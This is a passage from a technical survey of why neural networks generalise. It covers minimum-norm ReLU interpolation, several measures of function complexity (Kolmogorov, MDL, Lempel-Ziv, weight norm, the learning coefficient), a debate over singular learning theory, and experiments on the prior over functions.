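The results so far assume that the network has the smallest norm. Hanin calls it plausible but far from obvious that gradient descent finds such a network when weight decay is gradually reduced to zero, and leaves the problem open.

Shevchenko, Kungurtsev and Mondelli (2021), in *Mean-field Analysis of Piecewise Linear Solutions for Wide ReLU Networks*, studied networks with a single numerical input trained by noisy gradient descent, which adds a small random push to every step. As the hidden layer grows infinitely wide and the noise shrinks to zero, the trained function becomes a series of connected straight pieces with at most three kinks between neighbouring labelled inputs.

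Their analysis includes a case with two labels, 2 at x = −10 and 2 at x = 10, in which the result looks nothing like what a person would draw. A constant function fits perfectly, yet they prove that the trained function can't be straight between the two points. The network here has no unpenalised linear or constant term, so it must build everything from penalised units. To produce the constant 2, it needs a unit with a large bias. Using one unit for each label incurs a smaller penalty, because a modest slope adds up to 2 over a distance of ten. If the fit is exact and the biases are penalised, the function with the smallest penalty is about 0.04 near x = 0 and rises to 2 on both sides. Its penalty is about 0.4, a fifth of the constant function's penalty of 2.

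*Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) extends the analysis to any number of inputs. With two inputs, a unit's kink is a line across the plane, and with more inputs it is a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. The paper proves that the hidden units collapse into a small number of groups. The units in each group have their kinks in the same place and face the same way, so a single unit could replace them, and an infinitely wide network ends up equivalent to a finite one.

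The number of groups is at most 2P − 1, where P is the number of ways a flat surface can split the labelled points into two sets (one of which may be empty). With one input and M labelled points, P equals M, so there are at most 2M − 1 groups. The bound grows quickly with more inputs. Ten points with two inputs allow up to 91 groups, and 100 points with ten inputs allow about 35 trillion. This is only an upper bound, and in the paper's experiments, networks with 1,000 hidden units and two inputs settled on a handful of directions. But for data with many inputs, the theorem rules out very little.

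The theorem makes few demands on the data or the starting weights. The inputs only have to be distinct. Its other assumptions are heavier:

- The hidden layer becomes infinitely wide, and training runs forever at each noise level before the noise goes to zero.
- Weight decay stays switched on, so the final function may miss the labels slightly and isn't strictly an interpolator.
- The collapse result assumes that the distribution of the weights converges in a fairly strong sense as the noise vanishes, which nobody has proved in general.

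Ordinary gradient descent, without added noise or weight decay, is harder to analyse. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier results from two extreme cases. Boursier and colleagues showed in 2022 that if the training inputs are all at right angles to one another, training ends at the smallest-norm solution. Vardi and Shamir showed in 2021 that no such rule holds in general, using three examples with three inputs each and a single ReLU unit.

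Lai and colleagues study a case between these, where each example has so many random inputs that any two examples are nearly at right angles. They find that gradient descent ends close to the smallest-norm solution but usually not at it. With n labels and d independent inputs of equal variance, the upper and lower bounds on the distance between the two solutions' weights are both of order √(n/d).

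The gap between the trained solution and the smallest-norm solution is easiest to understand for a single unit that can output only positive numbers or 0. At the start, every example influences the weights. The first step lowers the unit's output to 0 on the examples with negative labels, so they stop influencing the weights. But their effect on the first step stays in the weights, and later steps, which depend only on the other examples, need not remove it. The smallest-norm solution has no such leftover. If all the labels are positive, every example keeps its influence and the two solutions are the same.

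These theorems cover networks of one or two units in which training changes only the weights w. They require d to be larger than a constant times n², a step size within a certain range, and small starting weights for which every unit is active on every example. The last condition matters because, in simulations of a single unit with random starting weights, a unit that started inactive on a positively labelled example stayed inactive on it, and training never fitted that example.

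Boursier and Flammarion cite a 2023 proof by Chistikov and colleagues that gradient descent can lead to the function with the fewest kinks that fits the data, even when another fitting function has a smaller norm. They suspect that people mistook a bias toward few kinks and a bias toward a small norm for the same thing because both so often lead to the same curve.

### Pieces and labels

For networks with one input, these results limit the complexity of the learned function regardless of network size. With four labels, the function has at most four straight pieces if the network has the smallest norm, with penalised biases and an unpenalised linear term, and at most eight under noisy gradient descent in the infinite-width limit. If the biases are unpenalised, the limit holds for only some of the smallest-norm curves. Each kink takes two numbers to specify, its position and its size, so at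 any fixed precision the bits needed to describe the function grow at most linearly with the number of labels.

That limit is real, but a lookup table grows at the same rate, so the limit alone doesn't show that a network has found a short rule. For example, if the labels come from x², the line joining the labelled points bends upwards at every point except the first and last, so any chain of straight pieces that fits 100 labels needs at least 49 kinks. The number of kinks needed grows with the number of labels, while the formula x² stays the same length.

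The bias works much better when the labels come from a function made of a few connected straight pieces. If the intended function in the four-point example is the single peak, the penalty on weights and biases recovers it exactly everywhere from the four labels, and further labels from it would add no kinks. If the intended function is instead the joined-dots line, the same labels and penalty give an error of 0.5 at x = 1.5, which a fifth label of 1 at that point would remove.

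With several inputs, a network's function can have more linear pieces than the network has hidden units. In *What Kinds of Functions do Deep Neural Networks Learn?*, Parhi and Nowak (2021) consider a single hidden layer with free biases and a free linear term. They show that for N labels and d inputs, where N is greater than d + 1, at least one of the functions with the smallest norm needs no more than N − (d + 1) units. Ten labels and two inputs therefore need at most seven units. But seven lines can cut a plane into as many as 29 regions, and the function can have a different slope in each, so it can have many more pieces than there are labels.

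Adding layers lets a small network draw much more complicated curves. Two ReLU units can compute a tent-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into another tent function doubles the number of linear pieces, so ten such layers, with 20 hidden units in total, produce 1,024 pieces. A network this small can therefore go up and down hundreds of times between two labelled points.

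Parhi and Nowak's theorem for deep networks is weaker than the results for one hidden layer. They define a penalty for functions built up in stages and prove that at least one function that minimizes it is a deep ReLU network with extra linear connections between its layers. This penalty is related to weight decay but differs from the usual sum of squared weights. The theorem doesn't establish that training finds this network or that every minimizer has the same form. None of these works proves that weight decay or gradient descent keeps the number of pieces in an ordinary deep network within a fixed multiple of the number of labels.

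## How to measure the complexity of a learned function

Counting straight pieces works well for functions of one variable, but by that count x² becomes more complex with every added label, even though its formula stays the same length. Other measures are based on programs, coded messages, compressed files or weights, and they can rank the same functions differently.

Four functions of 20-bit strings make the differences easy to see. Each assigns a 0 or a 1 to all 1,048,576 strings.

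- "First bit" outputs the first bit of the string.
- Parity outputs 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s.
- The random table lists the results of 1,048,576 coin tosses, one for each string.
- The pseudorandom table looks just as random, but a short program called a pseudorandom generator produced it from a few starting bits, the seed.

### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the object and then halts. For a function, the program must compute the function's output on every input. The conditional version, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input.

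"First bit" and parity each take about a line of code. The pseudorandom table also has a short program, made up of the generator and the seed. The random table almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than tables (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*). Fewer than one string in 2^c has a program at least c bits shorter than the string, so among million-bit tables, fewer than one in a million has a program 20 or more bits shorter than the table. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) uses a similar counting argument to show that some networks that store random bits have no description shorter than a fixed fraction of the number of bits stored.

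K depends on the programming language. A program written in one language can run in another if an interpreter comes with it, so changing the language changes K by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the object. That constant hardly matters for a table with a million entries, but the choice of language can determine which of the eight functions that fit the three-bit table is simplest. Each of those functions takes only eight bits to write out, while an interpreter can take thousands, and anyone can design a language in which "the first bit, except for a 0 at 101" is a single symbol. A claim about the simplest function on a handful of short inputs therefore means little unless the language is specified.

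No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K of every object. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) points out that any ordinary compressor gives an upper bound, because the compressed file and its decompressor together form a program that produces the original. This bound can be very loose. A standard compressor won't shorten the pseudorandom table at all, even though a short program can generate it.

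### Paying for the labels

Minimum description length (MDL) treats learning as sending the labels to someone who already has the inputs. In a two-part code, the sender first describes a hypothesis, then uses it to describe the labels. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, write the total length as |H| + |D:H|, where |H| is the number of bits for the hypothesis and |D:H| is the number of bits for the data given that hypothesis. Suppose 99 of 100 labels equal the first bit of their input. The raw labels take 100 bits. The rule "first bit" takes a few bits and the position of the one exception takes about 7 more, so describing the rule and its exception is much shorter.

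If an interpolator assigns probability 1 to its answers, the second part has zero length, so the total length is that of the function's description. This length depends on the code used to describe functions. A code that writes out every weight of a large network at full precision would give even "first bit" a very long description.

A prequential code transmits the training labels instead of describing the function directly. The sender and the receiver run the same learning algorithm, which predicts each label from the earlier ones. For each label, the sender sends −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the algorithm gave to the correct label. A label takes 1 bit if p is 0.5, 0.15 bits if p is 0.9, and 3.3 bits if p is 0.1. Once the receiver has all the labels, it can train the final network without receiving any more bits.

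Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use this to estimate the complexity of the final network alone. They subtract the number of bits needed to encode the labels if the final network had predicted them from the start. The remainder is the number of extra bits needed because the network was still learning, so a simple function, in this sense, is one that the algorithm learns from few examples. An exact calculation would require retraining after every label. Marty and colleagues retrained only at dataset sizes that grew exponentially, but the amount of computation still limited them to small networks and small images.

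The result depends heavily on the learner. A learner that assumes the answer is the parity of some unknown subset of the 20 bits, and solves the resulting equations, needs 1 bit for each of the 20 labels it can't work out from earlier ones and none for the rest. A learner that always predicts 50–50 needs 1 bit for every label, which is over a million bits for the whole table. One that confidently copies the labels of the nearest neighbours needs even more, because those predictions are wrong. On the random table, every learner needs at least 1 bit per label on average.

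### Compressed tables and small weights

Lempel-Ziv complexity is a practical stand-in for K. *Model selection in hybrid quantum neural networks* (2026) explains the idea, which also underlies the Zip format. A program reads a string of 0s and 1s from left to right and counts the new patterns. In the version used here, each piece is the shortest stretch that hasn't occurred earlier in the string. The outputs of "first bit", listed in numerical order of the inputs, are a run of 0s followed by a run of 1s, which makes three pieces: the first 0, the remaining 0s with the first 1, and the remaining 1s. Parity has at most 40 pieces, because each doubling of its table adds two stretches that have already appeared. A random table has roughly 50,000.

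The measure depends on the order of the inputs, because shuffling the rows of the table makes even the outputs of "first bit" look random. The table also doubles in size with every extra input bit, so for photographs a researcher can only measure the outputs on a chosen sample.

Parameter norm gives yet another ranking. As in the results for curves, the penalty is half the sum of the squared weights in a network with one hidden layer, excluding the biases. The single unit max(0, x₁) computes the first bit with a penalty of 1. The network can compute parity by adding up the bits and zigzagging between 0 and 1 as the sum rises, which takes 20 units with a total change of slope of 39. Each unit takes all 20 bits as input, which multiplies the penalty by √20, bringing it to about 174. For either random-looking table, the network can use one unit for each string labelled 1, and each of these units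 adds √20 to the penalty.

| Function of 20 bits | Shortest program | Lempel-Ziv pieces | Weight penalty of the network described |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | very short | 3 | 1 |
| Parity | very short | at most 40 | 174 |
| Pseudorandom table | short | roughly 50,000 | about 2.3 million |
| Random table | about a million bits | roughly 50,000 | about 2.3 million |

The penalties for the last three functions are only upper limits, because other networks might compute these functions with smaller weights. Even so, the measures disagree in two cases. Parity is about as simple as "first bit" by program length, but not by the size of this network's weights. The two random-looking tables score almost the same on the last two measures, but the shortest program for one is thousands of times longer than the shortest program for the other.

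Norm and program length agree under special conditions. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that for one idealised class of networks, the smallest norm of any network that outputs a given string approaches a constant times K/log₂K as K grows, where K is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string. Such a result can hold only if networks below a given norm can output only finitely many strings, so the weights must have limited precision. The result also concerns the network with the smallest norm, which isn't necessarily the one that training finds.

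The two measures diverge when weights have high precision. Abudy and colleagues point out that a network could store an entire text in the digits of one small weight. They therefore write each weight as a fraction and count the bits of the numerator and denominator. The weight 0.02234 is smaller than 0.1 but has a longer code, because it is written as 1117/50,000 rather than 1/10.

Abudy and colleagues also tested whether this matters in practice. They took small networks that already predicted the symbols of an artificial language perfectly and modified them under different penalties, using a genetic algorithm, which mutates networks and keeps the best. In one language, each string was some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, and the perfect network took 139 bits to describe. When the penalty was description length, the search ended with a 139-bit network that still predicted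 almost perfectly. Penalizing squared weights instead led to a 600-bit network, and encoding new strings with its predictions took 11.4% more bits than with the best possible ones. The experiment tests whether a penalty preserves a correct solution, which is easier than finding one. Ordinary gradient descent can't use the description-length penalty, because that penalty has no slope to follow.

### The volume around a solution

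Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded, measures complexity by how precisely someone has to set a network's weights. Start at weights where the loss has a local minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher. For small ε, this volume behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, describes λ as a measure of effective complexity near a solution. A lower λ means that more neighbouring settings are nearly as good.

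For example, a model might have two weights, u and v. If the loss is u² + v², the settings within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1 and making ε 100 times smaller leaves 1/100 of the area. If v has no effect and the loss is just u², those settings form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = 1/2 and the same change in ε leaves 1/10 of the area. In a model with d weights, λ = d/2 if the loss rises quadratically in every direction from the minimum, and redundant weights make λ smaller.

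*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects λ to description length. Its two-part code describes a hypothesis in log(total volume of weight settings / volume of settings close enough to the hypothesis) bits, so a hypothesis that takes up more volume has a shorter description. With n data points, a sensible tolerance for "close enough" is about 1/n, which makes the length of this description grow like λ log n. At a million data points, each unit of λ adds about 20 bits. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true source of the data exactly, and its result holds as n becomes large.

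Urdshals and colleagues compared estimates of λ with an ordinary form of compression on the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded the weights to coarser and coarser grids until the loss had risen by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ needed finer grids, and the relation was nearly linear over much of training (R² = 0.98). This supports using the estimates to measure how much a model can be compressed. But nobody knows the true λ of a large language model, and they warn that the estimates depend on the method's settings and probably differ from the true values.

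The table above has no column for the coefficient because the coefficient is defined for a particular setting of the weights in a particular network, with a particular source of data, and not for a function by itself.

### What a hundred labels can add

Training is a computation, so the same code, architecture, random seed and data produce the same network. This gives an elementary limit on K for the learned function f. A program for f can contain:

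1. the training procedure, including the architecture and the seed;
2. the training data;
3. an instruction to run the procedure on the data and apply the resulting network to the input.

The instruction has the same length c every time, so

K(f) ≤ K(procedure) + K(data) + c

Now suppose that the procedure and the training inputs come for free and only the labels are missing. A list of n yes-or-no labels takes n bits, and the inputs already show how many labels to expect. Therefore

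K(f | procedure, inputs) ≤ n + c

For 100 labels with two possible answers each, the limit is 100 bits plus a constant, even if the network has a billion weights. With ten possible answers, each label adds about 3.3 bits. If the labels follow a short rule, the program can contain the rule instead of a list of the labels, which lowers the limit.

Counting functions gives the same result without a constant. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label 100 inputs (about 1.3 × 10³⁰), so one procedure on one set of 100 inputs can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ functions. There are 2^1,048,576 functions of 20-bit strings, so the procedure can produce almost none of them.

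Random choices count as part of the procedure. Most training programs shuffle the examples before each pass through the data. A truly random order of 100 examples takes about 525 bits, so 1,000 passes could use about 525,000 bits, far more than the labels contain. Longer training uses more of these bits, as *SGD Through the Lens of Kolmogorov Complexity* (2021) notes. If a pseudorandom generator produces every shuffle from one seed, only the generator and the seed count. The paper also distinguishes the complexity of the weights from that of the function. Random starting weights have a long description, but the function they compute may be simple.

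*Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) reaches a similar limit without gradient descent. A program draws random weights from a pseudorandom generator until a network fits every label. The seed and the number of draws then describe the network. If one draw in 2^b fits, the search needs around 2^b draws, a number that takes about b bits to write down. The description is therefore short when random networks often fit the labels.

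A learned function can satisfy all of these limits and still generalise terribly. For example, a learner could memorise the 100 labels and use them to seed a pseudorandom generator that produces every other answer. Given the procedure and inputs, its function also has a complexity of at most 100 bits plus a constant, but it does no better than chance on new inputs.

The labels may also be a tiny part of the total information. A hundred colour pictures of 100 by 100 pixels take 24 million bits before compression if each colour value takes one byte, and a learned function can depend on any detail in them. Everything a pretrained network learned from earlier data counts as part of the procedure. Marty and colleagues remark that some complicated functions therefore take few bits to describe, since the learner already has most of what they need. An agent acting in an environment also receives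 observations along with its rewards, so one bit of reward may arrive with millions of bits of other information.

### Short, quick and understandable

A trained network can have a short description, because it is enough to specify the training procedure, even if that procedure takes a long time to run. For example, AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. Finzi and colleagues note that it used no human games and that both the rules and its learning algorithm are simple to describe, yet the resulting networks are large and play better than any person. The finished player has low Kolmogorov complexity because anyone could recreate it from the rules, the algorithm and the seed, but that doesn't make its moves any easier to follow.

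Some functions have short programs but no known network of practical size. For example, suppose the input is a 2,000-bit number and the label is 1 if its smallest prime factor ends in 7. A program of a few lines can find the label by trying every divisor in turn, but for some inputs this would take billions of years. A network of practical size would have to be much faster, and nobody knows a method that is fast for all such numbers.

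A time limit brings the measure closer to what networks can use. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) gives a formula from Finzi and colleagues, in which T is the time allowed:

MDL_T(D) = the smallest value of (length of P + expected bits to encode D using P), over programs P that finish within T

Finzi and colleagues call the length of the program in the best description epiplexity. It measures the structure that a learner with limited time can extract. A good pseudorandom table has almost no epiplexity because, without the seed, no fast program can predict it much better than chance, so the best description encodes it as noise.

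A time limit can also make the best program longer. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid turn on and off by a few simple rules, and shapes emerge that move and collide. An observer with unlimited time can simulate every step, so the rules are the best description. Finzi and colleagues argue that an observer without enough time to do this has to learn the kinds of shapes and how they behave, which takes more bits than the rules.

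None of the measures above counts how much effort a person needs to predict what a function will do, so a learned function that scores low on any of them may still be hard for a person to understand. A cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, is short and quick, but even someone who has read the code can't tell what it will output without working through the steps. A phone book is long, but it is quick to use and easy to understand.

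### Does singular learning theory explain simplicity bias?

According to singular learning theory, a Bayesian learner, which weighs all parameter settings by how well they explain the data, favours solutions with a low λ when the sample is large. Some popular introductions combined this with the idea that a low λ means a simple function to explain why networks generalise. Joar Skalse rejected that explanation in his essay *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*.

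Skalse's counterexample is a machine that fits fourth-degree polynomials with 15 adjustable numbers instead of the usual five, because it builds coefficients by multiplying several of them. Given the single data point (1, 1), both the constant 1 and x⁴ fit. Skalse chose the products so that there are more ways to change the numbers without changing the function around x⁴ than around 1, and he argued that the theory would therefore favour x⁴, the less plausible guess. The theory's theorems cover this machine as well as networks, so he concluded that they can't explain why networks in particular find simple functions. That depends on which weights produce which functions, which the general theorems don't specify.

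Daniel Murfet, who later led the compression study on the Pythia models, replied below the essay. He wasn't sure at first which polynomial had the lower coefficient, but he agreed that someone could build a model with the property Skalse wanted. In his view, this shows only that there are two notions of complexity. K is an absolute measure, the number of bits needed to specify a function from scratch, while the coefficient is a relative one, the number of extra bits needed to make a nearly correct setting of the weights slightly more accurate.

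Murfet then separated two questions. The first is how models with more weights than data points can generalise at all, when older criteria penalise every weight. He thinks the theory comes close to answering this, apart from doubts about its large-sample limit and about whether gradient descent resembles Bayesian learning. The second is why neural networks, among all such models, do well on the data people care about. He said the existing results were far from answering it, and Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet also accepted that some readers thought the theory had settled the second question.

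They still disagree about how much the theory contributes. Murfet considers it real progress to restate the second question as why networks have a low λ, along with low loss and one further quantity, on natural data. Skalse agrees that this restatement isn't trivial but expects to learn more from studying which functions the weights produce. He also thinks the large-sample limit misses the interesting cases, because almost any reasonable learner generalises with enough data. This seems a serious problem for anyone with 100 labels. Murfet answered that only experiments can show how large n must be before the limit is a good guide, and that it had worked well in a small model at fairly low n.

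Commenters also defended a link between λ and simplicity in real networks. One argued that when two neighbouring straight pieces of a ReLU curve line up, the kink between them disappears, and the network can move the point where they meet along the line without changing the function. A curve with fewer bends therefore leaves more of this freedom. Another considered a learner with four hidden units trained on data from a network with three, where the spare unit leaves some weights free and lowers λ. Skalse thought it likely that λ and simplicity go together in neural networks, and he agreed with one commenter that his polynomial machine was an unusual case. But he objected that the theorems don't establish this link, so it is an extra assumption about networks.

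Skalse's own explanation is that simple functions occupy a far larger share of the possible weight settings. One reply pointed out a gap in this explanation too. If a function occupies 1/2^b of all settings, about b bits are enough to identify it, so only simple functions can have large shares in any simply described machine. This is true of polynomials as well. But not every simple function has to have a large share, and networks may differ from other machines in which simple functions get almost none.

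## Which of the many fitting functions a network chooses

Skalse argues that networks find simple functions because far more of the possible weight settings produce simple functions than complex ones. One can check this in small networks by drawing the weights at random many times and counting how often the network computes each function.

### The prior over functions

The resulting frequencies estimate the prior over functions, P(f), which is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f. For a very small network, a short calculation gives P(f) exactly. Suppose a single neuron takes two input bits, multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂, and outputs 1 if the sum is above 0 and 0 otherwise. Both weights are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on 0. The output at 00 is always 0. The output at 10 depends on the sign of w₁, the output at 01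 on the sign of w₂, and the output at 11 on the sign of w₁ + w₂.

| Outputs at 00, 01, 10, 11 | Rule | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | always 0 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | at least one bit is 1 | 1/4 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | the first bit | 1/8 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | the second bit | 1/8 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | the first bit without the second | 1/8 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | the second bit without the first | 1/8 |
| any of the other ten functions | | 0 |

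A uniform choice would give each of the 16 functions a probability of 1/16. The neuron computes "always 0" four times as often as that and never computes parity.

Now suppose there is one label, a 1 at the input 10. Three rules in the table fit it, with prior probabilities of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If we draw random neurons and keep only those that fit, we get these rules with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The label eliminates some rules and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

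In this example the number of 1s in the output column is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier proof that all possible counts are equally likely for a neuron of this kind with any number of input bits. With seven bits there are 128 possible counts, so "always 0", the only function with no 1s, has a probability of 1/128. The many functions with a roughly even mix of 0s and 1s share the probability of their counts.

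For larger networks, the main result is an upper bound:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b)

Here K(f) is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, usually based on Lempel-Ziv compression. The constants a and b depend on the network and the complexity measure but not on f. Each additional unit of complexity therefore divides the highest possible probability by 2^a. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis found in 2018 that randomly drawn ReLU networks follow this pattern on functions of bit strings.

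The bound takes its form from a theorem about random computer programs. If the bits of a program are chosen by coin tosses, a particular program of length L comes up with probability 2^(−L), so objects with short programs turn up often. Levin proved in 1974 that, on a universal computer, an object's probability is within a constant factor of 2^(−K), where K is the object's Kolmogorov complexity. A network is not a universal computer, and the bound for networks is only an upper limit on the probability.

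A simple function can therefore be very rare. Mingard, Rees and colleagues give the example of a function of five input bits that outputs 1 exactly when the last two bits are equal. Its output column is 1001 repeated eight times, which compresses well, yet the function did not appear once in 100 million random networks.

### Why a bias toward simple functions can be too weak

The prior compares single functions, and there are far more complicated functions than simple ones. About 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), the chance of drawing any function of complexity K is proportional to

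2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K)

With α = 1, the two factors cancel, so all levels of complexity are equally likely. With α = 0.9, a particular function of complexity 10 is 2^90 times as likely as a particular function of complexity 110. But a random network is about 1,000 times as likely to compute any function of complexity 110 as any function of complexity 10.

So a prior that favours each simple function over each complicated one doesn't by itself imply that the fitted function will be simple. The same arithmetic applies after training. Suppose 64 of 128 possible inputs have labels, and the labels come from a rule that takes 20 bits to describe. An unrelated function matches all 64 labels by chance with probability 2^(−64). The unrelated functions of complexity K that fit therefore have a combined weight of about 2^((1−α)K − 64), compared with 2^(−20α) for the true rule.

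If α = 1, the lucky fits at each level of complexity have a total weight of 2^(−64) and the rule has a weight of 2^(−20), so the rule easily outweighs them. If α = 1/2, the lucky fits at complexity 128 have a total weight of 1 and the rule has a weight of 2^(−10). Together, these fits outweigh the rule about 1,000 to 1, even though each is 2^54 times less likely than the rule. This sketch ignores functions that are close to the rule but differ from it on a few unlabelled inputs.

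### The seven-bit experiment

To test whether the strength of the bias makes this difference, Mingard and colleagues varied it while keeping the architecture and the task the same. Their inputs were all 128 strings of seven bits, which allow 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The networks had ten layers, with 40 tanh units in each hidden layer. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

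The experimenters controlled the bias through σ, the spread of the bell curve from which they drew the starting weights (adjusted for layer width). When σ is small, similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers. When σ is large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until two neighbouring strings produce nearly unrelated outputs, which physicists call chaotic behaviour. Mingard and colleagues show that the prior becomes uniform in the limit of infinite width, depth and weight size, so every function is equally probable.

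They first drew 100 million random networks at each setting, without training them. At σ = 1, the functions were spread almost evenly over the levels of complexity, as if α were 1. At σ = 8, nearly all of them were complex, even though Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. The number of functions grows so quickly with complexity that it outweighs this bias.

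They chose a target function and gave the network its values on 64 randomly chosen strings. The other 64 strings were the test set, and their labels could be filled in any way, so 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) fit the training data. They trained each network with a variant of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples, and stopped as soon as the network labelled every training string correctly. They repeated this 1,000 times for each target and each setting of σ, with new starting weights and a new random choice of training strings each time.

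To score complexity, they compute the Lempel-Ziv count of the output column read forwards and backwards, average the two counts, and multiply by 7. A column of all 0s scores 7, and the highest score in a large random sample was 179. The three targets they examined most closely scored 31.5, 66.5 and 101.5.

On simple targets, the strongly biased networks (σ = 1) made far fewer errors than the weakly biased ones (σ = 8). The function the strongly biased networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target, while the weakly biased networks typically learned something more complex than the target. The gap in error narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets. For comparison, a learner that picks uniformly at random among the 2^64 fitting functions gets half of the test strings wrong on average, on any target.

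Another test used 100 labels, which left 28 inputs unlabelled and 2^28 fitting functions, about 268 million, few enough for a computer to list. The experimenters discarded every function above a chosen complexity and let each learner pick from the rest. The uniform learner did best when the cut-off equalled the target's complexity, and its error rose steadily as they raised the cut-off. The cut-off hardly affected the strongly biased networks, because they almost never chose a function much more complex than the target. In 10,000 samples, the complexity of the learned function was never much above 70 for the strongly biased networks and never much below 70 for the weakly biased ones.

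The counting argument also predicts how complex the learned functions should be. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all strings fits m randomly chosen labels with probability about (1 − ε)^m. For example, if 16 of its 128 outputs are wrong, it fits 64 labels about once in 5,000 attempts. Mingard and colleagues took the functions closest to the target at each level of complexity, calculated this probability, and multiplied it by the chance that an untrained network computes a function of that complexity. They compared the result with the trained networks using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and equals 0 when they match. They report an average divergence between the predictions and the trained networks of 0.27 at one setting of σ and 0.28 at the other, compared with 2.26 between the two sets of trained networks. Statistical tests could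 still distinguish most of the predictions from the measurements.

This is strong evidence for the account, because the same networks with the same number of weights generalise well or badly depending on the prior. But the tasks are tiny, and nobody would start a practical network at σ = 8. The experiments on images are more realistic but less conclusive. With 1,000 training images from MNIST or 5,000 from CIFAR-10, increasing σ or adding layers raised the test error, and random networks also tended to compute more complicated functions. When the experimenters replaced a quarter or half of the MNIST training labels with random ones, the gap in test error between the settings narrowed, as it had for complex targets in the seven-bit case. They could not calculate the predicted distribution for problems this large, so they rely on the resemblance to the seven-bit results.

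### Random sampling and gradient descent

The prediction above uses only the prior and the labels, and nothing about gradient descent, so its success suggests that training chooses among the fitting functions roughly as random sampling would. Random sampling here means drawing random weights until a network fits every label, as in the guessing search from the discussion of description length. This would be impractical for training a large network, since fitting 64 yes-or-no labels would take about 2^64 attempts with a prior that favours no function.

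In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021), Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis compared stochastic gradient descent with random sampling on more realistic tasks, using several types of network on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews. They calculated how often random sampling would find each function with an approximation based on infinitely wide networks, rather than drawing networks until one fitted. Stochastic gradient descent found each function with roughly the calculated probability. Chiang and colleagues (2023) did draw random networks until one fitted, in small experiments. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) report in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* that those networks generalised as well as the trained ones.

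If gradient descent and random sampling agree, any preference for simple functions in trained networks comes mostly from the architecture and the distribution of starting weights rather than from the optimiser. Their agreement alone doesn't show that such a preference exists, because they could also agree in a network with a uniform prior over functions, where both would nearly always find complicated ones.

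Mingard and colleagues also found a limit to this match when they replaced tanh with ReLU units. Making all the weights of a ReLU network larger mainly rescales the output without changing its sign, so the network computes nearly the same functions and the prior barely changes with σ. With the usual loss for classification, the trained networks also generalised about equally well at every σ. With squared loss, which pulls the outputs towards exactly 1 and −1, networks that started with large weights generalised worse. The prior can't explain this difference, since it barely changes with σ. Mingard and colleagues attribute the difference to solutions with smaller margins, in which the network separates the two classes less clearly relative to the size of its weights.

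Mingard and colleagues present their account as an answer to why networks with so many weights generalise at all, and leave open what makes one good network better than another. Changing the batch size, for instance, can alter accuracy by up to 5%, which a prior over functions doesn't predict. The approximation with infinitely wide networks also omits feature learning, in which a network changes its internal representation to suit the data. They think feature learning is probably an important part of why deep networks outperform other methods on large datasets.

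### A theorem about typical fitting networks

Buzaglo and colleagues proved that most fitting networks generalise if a small enough network could have produced the labels. They call this small network the teacher and the larger one that learns from it the student. Let p be the probability that a student with random weights computes the teacher's function. If the number of labelled examples N satisfies

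N > (−ln p + 3·ln(2/δ)) / ε

then a randomly drawn student that fits all of them has an error rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof treats guessing as a search through a list, as if the random students were written down in order before any labels were seen. One of the first 1/p or so students probably computes the teacher's function and therefore fits whatever labels arrive, so the search should end by then. The learner is in effect choosing from about 1/p functions fixed in advance, and the number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

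This leaves the size of p, which depends on how many of the student's weights have no effect. Suppose the inputs have 20 bits and both networks have a single hidden layer, with two hidden units in the teacher and 1,000 in the student. Each weight can take one of 16 values, including 0, with equal probability. The student has 22,001 weights and biases. To compute the teacher's function, it can do the following:

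- two of its hidden units copy the teacher's, which fixes 42 numbers;
- the 1,000 weights that lead from the hidden units to the output are either copies of the teacher's or 0;
- the output bias is also a copy.

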